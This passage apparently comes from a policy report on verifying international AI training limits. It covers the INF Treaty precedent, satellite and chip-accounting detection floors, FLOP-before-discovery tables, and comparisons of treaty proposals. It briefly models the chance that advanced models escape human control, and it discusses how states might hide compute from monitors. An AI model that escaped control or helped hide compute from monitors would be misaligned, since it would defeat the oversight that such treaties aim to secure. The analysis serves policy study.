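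America's allies were also slow to agree. According to the Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty*, some European governments did not at first find the evidence compelling, and Washington took more than three years to persuade its NATO allies. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, wrote that the United States had submitted no evidence. This changed in late 2018, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*. The Dutch government said it could independently confirm that Russia had developed the missile, and *Der Spiegel* reported that American officials had shared raw intelligence, including satellite images. NATO members then jointly concluded that Russia had violated the treaty.

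The delay probably had other causes besides protecting sources. The Obama administration wanted to save the treaty, and analysts needed time to be sure of their conclusion. The delay was less dangerous than a similar one would be under an AI treaty. James Mattis, the American defense secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

Six years passed between the first concerns and a public accusation, and another five before the withdrawal. A cluster of 16 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within those six years, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within the full eleven.

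### What a government can show to others

Suppose an informant tells the CIA that a Chinese warehouse contains 3,000 undeclared H100s, three times a treaty's limit. The CIA may be almost certain that the report is true, but it cannot name the informant, and satellite images show only an ordinary building with a few chillers. If the warehouse held 100,000, the United States could publish images of the cooling equipment and the substation, and other governments could buy their own images to check.

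If Washington needed other countries to join it in sanctions or a chip embargo, the enforceable limit would depend on the smallest cluster it could show them, even if it could find smaller ones. Based on the public evidence on satellites, the limit might be roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than 1,000. Satellite images would be much stronger evidence if the treaty required states to declare every large data center, because an undeclared one would then be a violation whatever it was computing.

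Secret evidence can help investigators find evidence they can share. After a tip about a warehouse, a government could buy sharper images of it, examine the owner's purchases or request an inspection. But if inspectors repeatedly went straight to the right building, the violator would realize that someone was informing on it.

A government willing to act alone could leave the treaty or resume its own training runs based on intelligence that nobody else had seen. The smallest cluster it could find would then matter more, although other countries might think it had invented the violation as an excuse.

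### Who would judge the evidence

Under most arms control treaties, each state decides for itself whether the others are complying. Deciding alone is quick and lets a state use all its secret intelligence, but its judgment may not persuade anyone else. A joint commission gives the accused state a chance to explain. The INF Treaty's commission met about the 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017, but it could not settle the dispute because neither side had to accept the other's account.

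An international body can be slow, though it may seem more impartial. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, and the United States shared its intelligence with the IAEA the following April. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its board then voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in violation, with Russia and China opposed, and the UN Security Council took no action.

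In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have a veto on the governing council. Either might therefore be able to block a finding against itself, although the other could still act on its own intelligence. Daley proposes that a jointly run technical body compare chip records with other evidence and request access to suspicious sites. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and on a series of responses, such as extra inspections followed by the loss of access to each other's markets. That would leave less to argue about in a crisis, but the two governments would still have to trust the technical body's staff.

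The United States and China now have a forum where they could raise such concerns privately. In September, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By November they had formalized their AI talks, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026). The proposed system is for incidents rather than suspected violations, but a government could use something similar to ask about a building before making a public accusation.

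### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect that if one state tried to gain control through superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. Fear of sabotage should discourage states from trying.

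A state could sabotage a rival on the basis of secret evidence, because it would not have to convince a commission or its allies first. But it would still have to find the rival's computing power in time, and locate it precisely enough to attack the right building. A project spread over 20 hidden sites might survive the loss of several. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to hide their data centers, and to refuse a treaty that required them to give rivals a register of every chip's location. The register would reveal little about the largest sites that satellites had not already shown, but rivals could use it to target smaller ones.

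## Which thresholds each level of monitoring can support

Monitoring can detect sites above a certain size, but most proposed treaties limit the number of operations in a training run. To judge whether such a limit is enforceable, negotiators have to work out how much training a hidden site could do before other states found and stopped it.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect that, as limits fall, the search for hidden chips will reach this point before the control of registered chips or the tracking of new ones does.

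Finding hidden data centers is the one task with no last resort, because governments cannot shut down a site they have not found. The other two tasks each have one. If inspectors could not tell what registered chips were doing, officials could cut the power to the building. If new chips kept disappearing on their way from the factory, governments could halt production, since only a few factories make them.

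Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this search stops working for sites below roughly 10,000 H100e, or below a higher threshold if a state conceals its sites. They do not say what training limit that would support.

### From the size of a site to the size of a run

Multiplying a hidden site's speed in practice by the time it stays hidden gives the largest run it can complete. For 10,000 H100e at 40% utilization, one year gives

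10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce a limit of 10^24, because a site they might miss would reach it in about three days and could do more than a hundred times that much computation in a year. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | FLOP before discovery |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, 40% utilization, one year | 1.2 × 10^26 |
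| Utilization of 30% | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Utilization of 50% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Newer chips: 23,000 H100e in the same 10 MW | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Discovery after one month | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Discovery after six months | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Discovery after two years | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Newer chips, 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization and two years together | 1.4 × 10^27 |

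Discovery time matters most, and utilization makes little difference. Even discovery within a month would leave time for ten runs of 10^24 FLOP. A site with newer chips that ran efficiently for two years could exceed 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the proposals. One site could reach close to 10^26 FLOP in a year, so satellites alone could not enforce a limit at that level with any confidence.

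Satellites may easily find a site above the detection floor, such as one with 100,000 H100e, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 29 days there, so other states would have to notice the site before training began.

A state could also divide its chips among many small sites, each below the floor. Whether a limit is enforceable then depends on the total number of hidden chips. If other states need a year to discover the project and respond, a limit of 10^27 FLOP is enforceable only if fewer than about 80,000 H100e are hidden, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP only if fewer than 80 are. If spreading out the training wastes half the computing, both chip counts double.

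### Four levels of monitoring

The table combines these calculations with the detection floors from earlier sections. Each level also includes the methods in the rows above it. Limits marked with an asterisk are derived from published detection figures, but no source proposes them in this form.

| Monitoring | Smallest hidden site likely to be found | Training limit it supports | Capacity threshold it supports | Definitions it can use | Main uncertainty |
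|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means only | About 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e | None at known sites; about 10^27 for a single hidden site* | 10 MW per site* | Power use and type of building | Secret intelligence abilities; projects split among small sites |
| Plus chip accounting | About the same, but records limit the total hidden stock | 10^27 for hidden chips, if fewer than 80,000 H100e are missing* | 10,000 H100e for older chips; much lower for new ones* | Number, speed and memory of chips | Chips made before the agreement or in China |
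| Plus inspections of declared sites | The same | 10^27 at declared sites, and possibly less as methods improve*; no change for hidden chips | The same, with exact counts at declared sites* | Training or inference; total FLOP of a run | Whether the equipment works at a large site whose operator is cheating |
| Plus domestic grid data and challenge inspections | 16 H100e with its own meter; about 2,000 H100e behind another customer's | 10^27 with about 800 random visits a year; 10^26 with about 6,700* | About 2,000 H100e* | Sites that share one training run | False meter records, private generators and refused visits |

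**National technical means** can support a rule about buildings, such as a requirement to declare every data center above 10 MW. They cannot support a training limit at a known site, because seeing the building does not reveal whether the training inside exceeds the limit.

**Chip accounting** is most useful for limiting the total hidden stock. To keep that stock below 80,000 H100e, monitors would have to trace 99.6% of a world stock of 20 million, or 99.84% of 50 million. Published estimates are much less accurate, so the states would need access to factory and sales records. New chips are easier to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking each one from the factory could work at any threshold in principle, although diverting a few chips is easier than diverting many.

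**Inspections of declared sites** make a training limit meaningful at the sites that hold most of the chips. The largest sites are the hardest to verify. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, could do roughly 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use 7% of that, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for at least 93% of the site's work. Inspecting declared sites also does not reveal hidden ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking declared data centers, treats undeclared ones as out of scope, though it acknowledges they are a very important problem.

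**Grid data and challenge inspections** can reveal much smaller sites, but only if the state provides honest records and accepts many inspections. The visit numbers are Parshall's yearly estimates for the United States, assuming inspectors do not know how large the clusters are. The MIRI draft would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers rules at a similar scale, for thousands of AI chips used for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller activities. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore require checks on much smaller activities than those the report covers.

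### How the four proposals compare

The plan by Miotti and colleagues fits the evidence on satellites best. It would ban clusters above about 10,000 H100e, almost exactly the smallest size satellites can detect. A cluster just below that size would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level at which the plan bans training. Likewise, a cluster of 100 H100e, the largest allowed without a license, would need eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which training requires a license.

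This design would force owners of the largest data centers to shut down most of their chips or split them up, because those centers already have about a hundred times the permitted computing speed. It also remains vulnerable to projects spread over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the plan includes a register of chip locations but does not track production, which would make missing chips harder to notice. The customer checks in ControlAI's related briefing would help against someone renting chips, but not against a government that hid its own chips.

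Aguirre proposes the same training ban but would allow much larger clusters. At his cap of about 100,000 H100e, a legal cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in ten months, so monitors would have to know what it was running. He proposes automatic reporting and recurring permission, which could control chips that have the necessary features. Rahman points out that current chips lack these features and that many can't have them added later, so the gap would last as long as those chips remained useful. Anyone running about 80,000 of them outside the system could break the ban within a year.

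Al Ramiah and colleagues give example thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a run, but a cluster at the capacity threshold would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. To make a hidden run of that size take a year, the capacity threshold would have to be about 800 H100e, and satellites and chip accounting cannot reliably find a cluster that small. Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely on hardware that blocks computation beyond a set limit, together with chip tracking and export controls. They acknowledge that several of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require changes to chips.

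Koopmanschap and Barten classify neither this proposal nor Aguirre's as including a method for detecting hidden capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues do include challenge inspections, but Koopmanschap and Barten count these as a check on registered sites. Inspectors would still need a reason to choose a particular building.

The MIRI draft has the most complete set of detection methods and the largest gap between its limits and what those methods can find. Its ban at 10^24 FLOP would require other states to find a hidden stock of 80 H100e within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that verification is practical because advanced AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. That argument is good for a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 but much weaker for 10^24.

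Scher and colleagues answer that a low limit leaves a margin for error, and that restrictions on research would stop better algorithms from eroding it. If danger did not begin until 10^26, for example, intelligence services could miss many small violations and still meet Nitze's standard. But the margin lasts only if the research restrictions work, and Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent covert state projects.

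### Choosing limits that others can check

States could check a treaty more easily if its main limit applied to computing capacity. Building a large cluster would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove what it had computed. But a capacity limit would also restrict harmless uses of AI, unless it allowed large clusters at declared sites.

A treaty has to define its threshold in a unit that suits the monitoring method, such as megawatts for satellites or number of chips for inspectors. Network speed is a riskier basis. Rahman describes an earlier American reporting rule for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. An owner could have escaped that rule by installing slower connections.

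A wide gap between the reporting level and the ban gives other states time to find a hidden site before it breaks the ban. Under a treaty that requires states to declare every site above 10 MW and bans only runs above 10^27 FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100e breaks the reporting rule as soon as it opens but needs eight years to break the more important ban. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty similarly started close monitoring well below the 150-kiloton limit.

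The MIRI draft and the plans by Miotti and Aguirre all have a hundredfold gap between the training runs they ban and the smallest ones they regulate. A tenfold gap would cover ordinary errors in estimating a site's capacity from its power. But if the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, it would cross a tenfold gap in about two years and a hundredfold gap in about four.

Negotiators could also use tiers, so that each owner's duties matched what others could check. One possible set, based on the detection floors, would be:

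| Size | Owner's duties | How other states would check |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | Accept permanent inspectors and checks on computing jobs | Satellites for the site; inspectors for its work |
| 10 to 100 MW | Declare the site and accept chip counts and random inspections | Satellites and chip records |
| 1,000 H100e up to 10 MW | Register the chips and show them on request | Factory and sales records |
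| Below 1,000 H100e | Do not combine the chips with others for a forbidden run | Mainly domestic police and informants |

The bottom tier would rely on each government to police its own companies and citizens. Rahman expects chip registers to work better against private groups than against states, which makes this approach more realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

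States could introduce the tiers in stages. A timetable that accompanies the MIRI draft would bring clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Smaller covered clusters would follow over two years. Since large sites hold most of the chips, monitors would quickly account for most of the world's computing power. But the delay would give a cheater time to move chips into small sites.

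A treaty needs review dates because both the danger and the detection floor change. Suppose a limit starts at 10^27 FLOP and has to fall threefold a year as algorithms improve. In just under two years, it would reach what a hidden site with 10,000 of today's H100s could do in a year. At the 1.5-fold rate that Rahman assumes under a treaty, this would take about five years. States that began with satellites and chip accounting would need to add grid data and challenge inspections before the limit reached that level.

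Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use tests of general ability to guide its decisions. If a new model matched the best earlier score with less compute, the panel could lower the limit. They would keep a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote. A treaty could give its technical body similar power.

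Tightening a limit can increase the gain from cheating as well as make violations harder to find. In a year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100e could do 120 times as much computing as a 10^24 FLOP limit allows for one model, but only an eighth as much as a 10^27 FLOP limit allows. *Plan A* applies the same reasoning when it slows AI development instead of halting it.

### The case against loosening the limit

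A limit can be easy to enforce and still allow the disaster it was meant to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the model is safe. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. A ban at 10^27 would allow runs up to 15 times as large, with better algorithms than OpenAI had then. Anyone who thinks the next few generations of AI could escape human control would see little benefit in such a treaty.

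Scher and colleagues would rather stop training too early than too late. If developers had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as prevent new training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Waiting would also mean that more chips were in circulation and that states had more reason to build secret data centers.

A strict limit might reduce the risk even if one state broke it. Suppose that any model trained with 10^27 FLOP has a 2% chance of escaping control, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under a loose limit, 20 companies each train one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If the models would all fail for the same reason, so that either all of them escape or none do, the chance is 2%. Under a strict limit, suppose there is a 30% chance that one covert project trains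 such a model. The risk is then 0.6%, or 3% if the project took fewer precautions and its model had a 10% chance of escaping.

The calculation leaves out what happens if the covert project succeeds and its model stays under control. A government that had secretly trained the world's only advanced model might gain lasting power over everyone else, whereas under a looser limit its rivals would have similar models. A strict limit may therefore be worth having even with some cheating if governments mainly fear losing control of AI, but they need a limit they can check if they are more worried about a rival's secret lead.

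Scher and colleagues recognize that fear of a covert project could destroy a strict agreement. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that such a project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligent AI themselves. A similar objection applies to keeping AI chips at all, since a state that openly left the treaty could use its declared data centers immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states had dismantled this infrastructure, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. They would still keep the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification and enforcement would be enough, and because people could go on using existing AI systems.

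Governments could combine a low domestic limit with a higher international one. Each could ban runs above 10^24 FLOP at home and use its own police to enforce the ban against companies, while promising other states only what monitoring can verify, perhaps that no run exceeds 10^27 FLOP. This would stop most private developers at the lower limit. But between the two limits, each government would have to trust the others to obey their own laws.
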